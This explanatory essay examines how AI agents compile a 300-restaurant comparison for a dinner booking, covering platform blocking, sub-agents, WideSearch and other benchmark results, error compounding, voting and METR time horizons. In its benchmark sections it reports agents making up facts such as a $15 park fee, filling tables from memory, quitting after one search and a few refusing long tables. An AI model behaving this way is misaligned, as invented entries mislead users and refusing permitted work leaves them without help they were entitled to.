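The platforms have a strong case for restricting agents to protect their servers, and a weaker one for requiring payment. A site that must protect its servers has good reason to limit how often any visitor can check for tables. Yelp's policy goes further, since it would block an agent that made only one request but hadn't paid for a licence. Yelp may reasonably want payment for information it has collected over many years, but that is a commercial reason, and it makes an agent's access to reviews depend partly on which contracts its maker has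 signed.

Meta has responded by making deals that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. Similar agreements with booking platforms could limit how often agents check availability, and could let restaurants see who is booking. They would also favour large companies over a small developer that can't afford 20 licences.

### What blocking does to the comparison

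Suppose 100 of the 300 restaurants take bookings only through a platform that blocks the agent. The agent compares the other 200 and recommends one. The user, who asked for the best of 300, sees no sign that a third of them were left out.

The damage depends on which restaurants are blocked. If the blocked 100 are a random third, there is about a 30% chance that all three suitable restaurants remain in the comparison, and about a 4% chance that none does. If none remains, the agent may tell the user that no restaurant meets the requirements when three do. More often, it will find one or two of them, and the user won't learn about any better one it missed.

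An agent will miss some kinds of restaurant more often than others. Platforms that specialise in restaurants with more demand than tables have the most reason to keep bots out, so an agent may miss many of the places people most want to visit. Any comparison based on listings will also leave out restaurants that take bookings only by phone. A user who wants a quiet room and careful handling of an allergy might do best at a small restaurant where the owner answers the phone, but an agent that relies on listings would overlook that kind of place.

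Two agents could also give different answers to the same request because they have access to different platforms. If ChatGPT recommends one restaurant and Instinct another, the reason may be that only one of them could find both restaurants, though the user may assume that they rated the food differently.

The agent can prevent much of this confusion by recording "no" separately from "unknown". It should list a restaurant as full only if the restaurant says so, and as unknown if nobody picked up the phone or the platform refused the agent. It can then tell the user, along with the shortlist, that it checked 212 of the 300 restaurants, that 60 were on a platform that does not allow agents, and that 28 did not answer. The user might look through those 60 on the platform's own app, which people can still use.

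Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, already expects makers of personal agents to explain their products' limitations, according to Business Quarter. Makers could reasonably include a list of the platforms their agent cannot use. The list would need frequent updates, since some users who reported problems with Cars.com and Amtrak had been able to use them until a few weeks earlier.

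## Building a complete and correct comparison table

The agent collects menus, booking calendars and transcripts from listings, web pages and phone calls. To compare the restaurants, it has to turn these into one table. It can leave out some of the 3,000 facts or get some wrong, even though few of them are hard to find on their own.

### How an agent fills 300 rows

The agent starts by listing the candidates. It might combine listings from a booking platform, a map service and a review site, since each covers some restaurants that the others miss. The combined list will contain duplicates, such as "The Fig Tree" and "Fig Tree Bar & Kitchen" at the same address. Branches of a chain share a name, so the agent should compare addresses and phone numbers as well as names. When it is unsure whether two entries match, it should keep both, because a duplicate only wastes a call, while merging two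 different restaurants loses one of them.

The lead agent then splits the rows, for example by giving ten restaurants to each of 30 sub-agents. A sub-agent knows nothing about the dinner except what is in its instructions. These have to give the date, the time and the number of guests, and define each column so that all 30 record the same thing:

| Fact | Format | An answer that is hard to compare |
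|---|---|---|
| Table for six on Saturday | A start time and length, "none" or "unknown" | "Busy, but might fit us in" |
| Price a head | Pounds, with drinks and service | "££" |
| Nut allergy | "Separate pans and fryer", "shared", "no guarantee" or "unknown" | "Has nut-free options" |
| Noise | 0 to 10, with the sentence that supports the score | "Great atmosphere" |

Each cell also needs a source and a time, such as "19:30 free, OpenTable, Thursday 14:10". Ordinary code can then join the 30 sets of rows. The agent needs a rule for which source to believe when two disagree. It should use the latest answer on whether a table is available, but trust the chef over a reviewer about the allergy, however recent the review.

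If the list of restaurants is fixed, the agent can stop when every cell has an answer or has had, say, three failed attempts. It is harder to know whether the list itself is complete, but the overlap between sources gives a rough idea. Suppose one platform lists 200 restaurants in the area, another lists 150, and 100 appear on both. The first platform covers two-thirds of the second one's restaurants. If it also covers two-thirds of all restaurants in the area, there are about 300. The two platforms list 250 between them, so about 50 are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that being on one platform makes a restaurant no more likely to be on the other. Restaurants that avoid one platform probably tend to avoid the other too, so more than 50 are likely to be missing.

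The agent can leave most cells empty. If it checks the hard requirements one at a time, dropping restaurants that fail, and collects the other seven facts only for the last three, it needs 396 facts instead of 3,000. But an early mistake is hard to undo, because the agent never looks again at a restaurant it has ruled out.

### Why one agent runs out of room

A model's context window is the amount of text it can work from at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If checking one restaurant adds 5,000 tokens of menus, reviews and transcripts, checking 300 adds 1.5 million. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a window of 262,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *WideSearch* leaderboard. At that rate, its window would be full after about 52 restaurants.

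An agent can summarise or delete old text to make room, but it may lose a fact it needs later. Its work can also get worse before the window is full. *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this context pollution, where irrelevant text from earlier parts of the task builds up and hurts the agent's performance on later parts. For example, an agent reading the 50th menu still has the other 49 in its window.

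With sub-agents, each window holds ten restaurants, or 50,000 tokens. If each sub-agent returns its ten rows in 2,000 tokens, the lead agent receives 60,000 tokens in total. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes delegation as a way of managing context in which each sub-agent starts from a short brief and returns only a compressed report to the lead agent.

Sub-agents also save time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's system of parallel sub-agents finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But adding more sub-agents doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time saved depended on how well the lead agent organised the work, especially whether it avoided needless waiting and repetition. In Xu and colleagues' system, the lead agent waits for every sub-agent before it continues. If one sub-agent is on hold with a restaurant for 20 minutes, the round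 takes 20 minutes, even if the other 29 finish in five.

A drawback of compression is that the lead agent can't see what a sub-agent left out. A restaurant's page might offer nut-free dishes but say two paragraphs later that the kitchen can't rule out traces of nuts. If the sub-agent reports only the dishes, the lead agent can't tell from the report that a warning is missing.

Some models also don't delegate when they can. *SearchSwarm* gave an existing research model, Tongyi DeepResearch, a tool for calling sub-agents, and the model never used it. After the model was trained to delegate, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, rose from 43.4% to 68.1%.

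### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers score a table by comparing it with a reference table that they believe is correct. Recall is the share of the facts in the reference table that the agent found. Precision is the share of the facts the agent entered that are correct. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the agent fills in 240 of the 300 rows, or 2,400 of the 3,000 cells, and 2,160 of the filled cells are correct. Its precision is 2,160 ÷ 2,400 = 90%, its recall is 2,160 ÷ 3,000 = 72%, and its F1 is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. An agent that returned only one perfect row would have 100% precision and 0.3% recall, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of only 0.7%.

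Researchers call this score item F1 when they count single facts. For row F1, they count whole rows, and a row with any wrong cell counts as wrong. If the 240 wrong cells in the example all fell in 24 rows, the other 216 rows would be correct and row F1 would be 80%. Row F1 would drop to zero if every row had one wrong cell. The strictest measure is the success rate, the share of tables that match the reference table completely.

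All of these measures count every wrong cell equally, regardless of how much the mistake matters. A wrong deposit counts the same as a wrong answer about nuts.

### Few wholly correct tables in 2025

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 questions with large tables as answers, half in English and half in Chinese. One question is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, with dates, cities and venues, which takes 533 rows. The answers average 939 facts for the English questions and 2,001 for the Chinese ones. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower average of 451 for the same test, so the sizes are rough. By the count in *WideSearch*, only 18 of the 200 answers have more than 3,000 facts, so a full table for the dinner would be among the largest.

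The questions came from real users, and annotators rewrote them until each had one correct answer. An annotator then searched the web to compile the complete table. The researchers dropped any question that a language model could answer without searching, or that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. They had software and human experts grade the same sample answer to each question, and revised the question or its reference table if the two grades agreed less than 95%. On a sample of 100 questions, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per question.

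To grade an answer, software matches each row in the answer to a row in the reference table by a key, such as the date of a concert, and compares the two rows cell by cell. A language model judges cells where different wording can mean the same thing. When human experts graded 200 answers, their judgements matched the software's about 98% of the time.

Wong and colleagues tested seven model set-ups as single agents with a search engine and a page reader, then as lead agents that could also create sub-agents. They also tested the web-browsing modes of three commercial products. Each system tried every question four times. These are some of the results, with scores averaged over the four attempts:

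| System | Wholly correct tables | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 0.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with sub-agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| OpenAI o3 with sub-agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial product | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| One person, on 20 of the questions | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

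The best system got about one table in 20 completely right. People did better but still got only 20% right, even though they could use any tool, including AI assistants, and take as long as they liked. That figure comes from ten people answering two questions each, so it represents four correct tables. Wong and colleagues add that several people checking each other's work can get close to 100%, but they made the reference tables this way, so the claim is true almost by definition.

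Using sub-agents raised item F1 by 3 to 7 percentage points for every model but hardly changed the share of completely correct tables. It also led to many more searches. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made about eight per question on its own and 28 with sub-agents.

Every system had lower recall than precision, so leaving facts out was a bigger problem than getting them wrong. With sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 4 had 69% precision and 60% recall. Wong and colleagues traced some of the gaps to poor planning. One agent had to list leading universities with their fees and application deadlines, but it searched for the rankings and never looked up the fees. Other agents gave up early. When a search for the growth rates of African countries returned only a regional average, one agent apologised and stopped, although the World Bank publishes the figures by country.

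Other agents entered false facts. One gave Harvard's minimum grade for a master's degree in civil engineering as 3.0, a figure taken from a University of Houston page. Another found no entrance fee for Everglades National Park for June 2025 and made up a fee of $15. A sub-agent researching restaurants could easily make the same mistakes by copying the allergy policy of a place with the same name in another city, or by filling an empty price cell with a plausible £45.

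Some attempts failed for simpler reasons. Agents wrote tool calls in the wrong format, produced broken tables or ran out of context. A few refused to answer because of the table's length.

Repeated attempts helped with single facts more than with whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each question and kept its best result. Item F1 rose to nearly 80%, but even with 128 attempts the model produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the questions. A user would do worse, because picking the best attempt requires the reference table, which a user doesn't have.

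### Higher scores in 2026

These scores are now out of date. OpenRouter (2026), which gives developers access to many companies' models, reported on 11 August 2026 an item F1 of 84.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine. LLM Stats lists 80.8% for Kimi K2.6, 79.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 74.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. These are presumably also item F1 scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* advertises the model's ability to run swarms of sub-agents.

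The best item F1 has risen from 62% to 84% in about a year, slightly above the 82% that individual people scored on their 20 questions. Some of the gain may come from newer models having learned more of the answers in training. The questions ask about facts that don't change, and Wong and colleagues removed only the questions that 2025 models could answer without searching.

An item F1 of 84% is still well short of a reliable table. If precision and recall were both 84%, a table of 3,000 facts would contain 480 wrong entries. Item F1 also doesn't measure how many tables are entirely correct. In results from *WebSwarm* (2026), a system with sub-agents reached an item F1 of 68.8% on the English questions but got only 6.0% of the tables entirely right. Some newer papers, such as *FALCA* (2026), report only item F1 on this test. The 2025 scores also still appear in newer papers, including in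 the comparison table of *InfoSeeker* (2026), so a reported success rate of 5% may be out of date.

### When each row takes several steps

Most WideSearch questions make it easy to identify what belongs in the table. Lan and colleagues tested agents on 220 questions where this takes more investigation. For example, an agent might have to find the ten Chinese makers of electric cars with the fastest sales growth in a given month, then list the price and range of each maker's three best-selling new models. They made 135 questions by replacing a name in a WideSearch question with a puzzle, and the other 85 by adding a table to an existing puzzle.

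The best system, an agent framework called WebSailor running Claude Sonnet 4, got 2.39% of the tables completely right, with an item F1 of 32.9%. Many agents did worse than language models that answered from memory. The models averaged an item F1 of 26.6% without tools, while the agents averaged 20.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost many points as an agent because in about 24% of cases it produced an invalid table, called tools incorrectly or didn't finish.

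Agents often returned an empty table after an error instead of trying another route. Some identified the right subject but then filled in the table from memory. Others found a useful page but didn't open it, or relied on a summary that omitted the detail they needed. In 25% of cases the agent ran out of context. The work could also be expensive, even though the result was usually wrong. One system running GPT-5 cost about $2.75 per question, and more than $6.80 when it had to retry failed steps.

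Filling in a table of restaurants for dinner is mostly a wide task, since each restaurant's name and address are easy to find. But checking whether a restaurant can accommodate a nut allergy can take several steps. The agent may have to read the menu, a separate allergen sheet and the chain's policy on shared fryers, then phone the branch.

### Training a lead agent and its sub-agents together

Developers usually write instructions that tell a lead agent how to divide up its work. Xu and colleagues instead trained a model to divide up the work itself. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and used copies of it as the lead agent and the sub-agents. The lead agent could only create sub-agents, up to ten at a time for up to ten rounds. The sub-agents searched and read pages.

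The researchers built 20,000 practice questions with tables as answers and mixed them with ordinary questions. After each attempt, every agent in the team received the same reward, based mainly on how well the final answer matched the reference. They adjusted the training so that the lead agent gained nothing by creating extra sub-agents that didn't improve the answer. They also trained a single agent on the same material, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of sub-agents. These are the item F1 scores on WideSearch:

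| | One agent | Lead agent with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Using sub-agents raised the score by 11 to 12 points, and training raised it by 8 to 9. The trained system with sub-agents almost matched a single DeepSeek-R1 agent, whose model is about 170 times larger, but only 0.4% of the trained system's tables were completely correct.

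Training also let the model benefit from more sub-agents. The untrained model improved with the first few sub-agents but got worse with ten, probably because the lead agent couldn't sort out their conflicting answers. The trained model kept improving up to ten. Xu and colleagues also tried using the trained model only as the lead agent or only for the sub-agents, and item F1 rose by about the same amount either way. Trained sub-agents improved results for whole rows more than a trained lead agent did, as one wrong answer is enough to spoil a row.

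These experiments used one small model and at most ten sub-agents, so they don't show how a 2026 model would manage the 30 sub-agents in the dinner example. They do suggest that adding sub-agents can make a table worse if the lead agent combines their answers poorly.

### Estimating how much is missing

An agent with an incomplete table can still be useful if it can estimate how much is missing. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The agent sees an article's opening summary and writes search queries to find the remaining passages, an average of about 46 per Wikipedia article. The researchers have the whole article, so they know exactly what share the agent has found.

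The best of six models found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of the survey passages. How the agent kept its notes mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-235B found 27.5% of the Wikipedia passages when it worked from a full record of its searches, and 41.0% when it saw each retrieved passage only once. When the researchers showed it the article's structure with the gaps marked, it found 57.6%.

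A comparison table helps an agent notice missing facts, because each one leaves an empty cell. But the table can't show that an option, such as a restaurant, was left off the list of candidates.

Kim and colleagues then showed the models partly complete sets of passages and had them estimate what share of the full set they had. Four of the six models did worse than a constant guess of the average share. All six tended to overestimate when the set was nearly empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated a nearly empty set as nearly complete, while GPT-4o-mini rarely recognised a complete one.

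The researchers corrected for this by measuring each model's errors on examples with known answers and using them to calculate a margin wide enough to contain the true share 90% of the time. For the best model on Wikipedia, GPT-oss-120b, the margin was 38 percentage points either way. If the estimated share found is 60%, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 98%.

*SeekerGym* doesn't show whether agents stop at the right time, because they don't decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues propose that an outside rule stop the agent once its estimate, minus the margin, reaches a target set by the user. With a margin of 38 points, an estimate of 100% supports a claim of only 62%, so the rule would never stop the agent for a user who wanted 90% of the restaurants. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the margin is 74 points, so the highest target the rule could meet is 26%.

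The six models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may judge their progress better. For now, an agent comparing restaurants should decide when to stop by counting empty cells and checking the overlap between sources, which is safer than relying on its own judgment that it has finished. Some agents in WideSearch gave up after one failed search, which suggests that stopping too early is a more common mistake than stopping too late.

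### Free tables and phone answers

These tests use facts that stay the same, because otherwise the reference table would go out of date and the scores would mean little. Wong and colleagues chose questions with stable answers, and Lan and colleagues added dates to theirs. But a free restaurant table on Saturday can be booked while the agent is still working. If a tenth of the remaining free tables go each hour and nobody cancels, about 16 of the 60 restaurants that had a table at the start will be full after three hours, so an agent could record every cell correctly and still recommend a restaurant that has no room.

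The answers in WideSearch are also all on the public web, where an agent can open the same page twice and compare. An agent that phones a restaurant may get only one conversation, and the waiter may give a different answer from the chef. Some restaurants won't pick up, and some platforms block agents, so parts of the table may stay empty however well the agent works. A fairer test could use simulated restaurants with bookings that change during the task and staff who sometimes don't answer or don't know. Because the restaurants are simulated, the researchers would know the correct table at every moment.

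The scoring would also have to change. In a grading example from Wong and colleagues, a cell with no answer scores zero, the same as a cell with a wrong number, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. In the dinner comparison table, "unknown" in the allergy column leads to another phone call, while a wrong "separate pans and fryer" could make a guest seriously ill.

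## How errors add up over many steps

The harm errors do depends less on the error rate than on how the steps rely on each other. An agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong may fail to book a table four times out of ten, but the same error rate in a comparison table may never affect the user's choice.

### When every step has to succeed

To book a table through a restaurant's website, the agent has to open the page, choose Saturday, set six guests, pick 19:30, enter the user's details and confirm. If it gets any step wrong and doesn't notice, the booking fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task with a 99% success rate at each step therefore succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

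METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. By the formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that rate to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could now complete a task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

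The same researchers also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a simple artificial task, along with the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. If accuracy starts to fall before an agent has made any mistake, pⁿ calculated from its first few steps overestimates the chance that it will get every step right.

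The formula counts any mistake as a failure of the whole task, but an agent that picks the wrong date may notice it on the confirmation page and go back. If the agent catches and fixes a share r of its mistakes, its chance of completing all n steps is (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that catches 80% of its mistakes completes 50 steps 90% of the time, instead of 61%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared failed attempts by GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. For example, a booking form will reject an impossible date, but it will accept the wrong Saturday and give the agent no sign of the mistake.

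With enough checking, a chain of steps can be very long. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of making every move correctly, the error rate per move has to be below about one in 1.5 million.

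Their system, MAKER, assigned each move to separate agents, which saw only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks and voted on what to do. It completed the puzzle without an error. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy is known in advance and the position of the disks contains everything else an agent needs to choose the next move. An agent phoning a restaurant has no such rule for working out whether the kitchen uses a shared fryer, so it has to rely on what the waiter says.

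### Errors spread over 300 rows

Most steps in the dinner task don't depend on each other, so a mistake about one restaurant doesn't affect the facts about another. If the agent gets each fact right 98% of the time, about 60 of the 3,000 facts will be wrong. A row of ten facts has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of being entirely correct, so about 55 of the 300 rows will contain an error.

The chance that all 3,000 facts are correct is practically zero. To have even a 50% chance of producing a perfect table, the agent could make only about one error per 4,300 facts. This is why so few tables in the WideSearch test were completely correct, even when most of their facts were right.

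Errors in the comparison table matter only if they remove a suitable restaurant or let an unsuitable one through, though. Recording the wrong deposit for a fully booked restaurant, for example, doesn't affect the result.

### Why most of the matches can be false

Suppose an agent checks 300 restaurants, three of which are suitable. It passes a suitable restaurant 95% of the time and wrongly passes an unsuitable one 2% of the time. On average, it passes about 2.9 suitable restaurants (3 × 0.95) and 5.9 unsuitable ones (297 × 0.02). About two-thirds of the restaurants it passes are unsuitable, even though it judges 98% of the 300 correctly.

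The result depends heavily on how many restaurants qualify. If 60 did, the same agent would return 57 true matches and about five false ones, so 92% of its matches would be genuine. Extra conditions make an agent more useful, but they also reduce the number of restaurants that qualify, so each match is less likely to be genuine.

An agent can return fewer false matches by judging each hard requirement separately. Suppose it has a 2% chance of error on each of the three requirements, instead of on the overall verdict. A restaurant that is both full and too expensive then gets through only if the agent makes two mistakes. If the shares assumed earlier for free tables, prices and allergies hold in every part of the list, 33 restaurants fail exactly one requirement, and nearly all the false matches come from these. On average, the agent would return 2.8 true matches and 0.7 false ones. In roughly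 one search in four, the matches would still include a restaurant that isn't safe for the guest with the allergy.

Checking the matches again also helps and takes far fewer enquiries than the original search. If the agent repeats its overall judgement on the nine or so matches, with the same error rates and with new mistakes independent of the old ones, about 2.7 true matches and 0.1 false ones remain. Without a second check, ranking the matches can make matters worse, because a restaurant may come top partly because of an error in its favour, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

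### The same mistake in every row

Suppose the user asks on a Friday evening for a table "next Saturday", meaning eight days away, and the lead agent takes it to mean tomorrow. It sends that date to all 30 sub-agents, which then collect 300 accurate answers about the wrong evening.

An average error rate hides this danger. The expected number of wrong availability cells is three per search whether the lead agent has a 1% chance of misreading the date or the sub-agents make separate mistakes in 1% of the cells. With separate mistakes, about 95% of searches contain at least one wrong cell, but very few contain more than ten. If the only risk is a misread date, 99% of searches contain no wrong cells and 1% have all 300 wrong. The agent can prevent a misread date by asking the user to confirm it before the search.

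Voting works well against separate mistakes. Suppose three checks each have a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, and the agent accepts the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the checks are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

In the table of 3,000 facts, this would cut errors from 60 to about four. It would also take 9,000 lookups and, for facts available only by phone, three calls to each restaurant. It makes more sense to check only the facts that could change the choice.

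Voting helps much less when the checks share a cause of error. Three sub-agents that read the same outdated menu will agree on the same wrong price. Suppose half of the 2% error rate comes from shared causes and half from separate mistakes. Voting removes nearly all the separate mistakes but none of the shared ones, which leaves an error rate of about 1.03%. The table would have about 31 wrong facts instead of four, and adding more checks of the same kind would hardly help.

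The agent should therefore check different sources as well as repeat the question. To check a price, it might compare the menu on the restaurant's website, the booking platform and the answer from a phone call. These sources can still share an error, for example if the website and the waiter who answers the phone both use an old menu. Copies of one language model may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so agreement among three sub-agents that read the same transcript is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate calls.

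For the nut allergy, the agent could accept a restaurant only if all three checks agree that it is safe, instead of relying on a majority vote. If the checks really are independent, and each recognises a safe restaurant 95% of the time and wrongly passes an unsafe one 2% of the time, this rule would keep 86% of the safe restaurants and pass only eight in every million unsafe ones. A majority vote would keep 99% of the safe restaurants but pass about 1,200 in every million unsafe ones. Losing one safe restaurant in seven is a reasonable tradeoff for passing so many fewer unsafe ones.

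### Measuring a chain in hours

The steps in most tasks are hard to count. Choosing a date on a booking calendar might be one step or five, depending on what counts as a step. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It has agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

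Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for the curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, which gives:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the task length and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the task length squares the success rate.

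The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p, as T50 × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A user who wanted 99% reliability from the agent with a one-hour horizon could give it only tasks that take a person about 50 seconds or less.

If a task is a chain of many subtasks and any failure ends the attempt, one would expect a constant risk of failure. Ord therefore took the formula's good fit to METR's early data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. About half of people succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. Ord puts the prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but his formula gives about 0.4%, so the gap is larger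 than he suggests. People may recover better from mistakes, but the data combine people of different abilities, and Ord notes that this alone would make the curve fall more slowly.

### Where the formula misses

METR's figures can be used to test the formula, which predicts the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for every agent. Ord reports the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes those for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

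| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's formula | Any length | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Given Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27 minutes. It also predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, compared with 80% on METR's curve. The formula therefore overstates the model's reliability on short tasks.

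One reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half ten hours. Each kind follows Ord's formula exactly. Together, they give an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks bring the average success rate below 80% early, while the easy ones slow its fall to 50%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

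METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a mixture. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had varied results on the rest.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 lies in this range, so a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

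The estimates are uncertain too. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for its original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. After adding tasks, it revised the estimate to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that lengthened all the human times by the same factor wouldn't change the ratio, so it can't explain why the ratio is so low.

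Agents may also become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Fergus Hamilton fitted curves of this kind to METR's data, and Ord then abandoned the constant risk for a falling one in February 2026. Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show whether risk rises, falls or stays constant within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a curve of any slope even if the risk within each task rises, and many curves, though not all, also fit a constant or falling risk. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to observe an agent attempting the same task several times.

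### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of them. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. Someone who uses an agent to book dinner every week would care about pass^k.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. The agents deal with simulated airline passengers and shoppers, and must follow the company's rules. Software checks whether an agent has succeeded by comparing the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct result. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shopping tasks was below 25%.

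Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%, while one that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. Most agents fall somewhere between. On VitaBench's dining and other on-site tasks, for example, the best model completed 25% of the tasks in all four attempts. Its average success rate was 56.8%, so it would have done this for only about 10% of the tasks if every task were equally hard.

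*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate an agent's consistency from its overall ability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an average can still hide changes in opposite directions. A software update might make an agent more consistent at booking tables but less consistent at cancelling them, leaving pass^k unchanged. The paper therefore compares repeated attempts task by task.

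In METR's data, a model's repeated runs at a task also tend to have the same result. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all the runs matched in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Zhao also cites an October 2026 analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which requires only one success. Under Ord's formula, it would be four times shorter, because succeeding four times at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task. Zhao shows that mixing easy and hard tasks doesn't change the factor of four if the mix is the same at every length.

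The smaller factor is therefore evidence against a constant risk. It would fit a risk that rises during a task, for example because early mistakes cause later ones, or tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao ran a similar test on individual models and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any of them. For the five strongest models in METR's older set of tasks, the results pointed to a rising risk. In the newer set, the results depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

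These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including one about the mix of tasks. Zhao suggests having agents attempt the same task at several lengths, which would show more directly how the risk changes with length.

In the dinner example, a second attempt can help only to a limited extent because runs tend to agree. If an agent missed a restaurant because the phone line was busy, it may well succeed next time. If it can't operate a particular booking calendar, it will probably fail again, and the user would do better to check that restaurant another way.

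### What time horizons mean for 300 restaurants

Newer models have much longer horizons. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, puts the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that one can infer little about real work from such figures.

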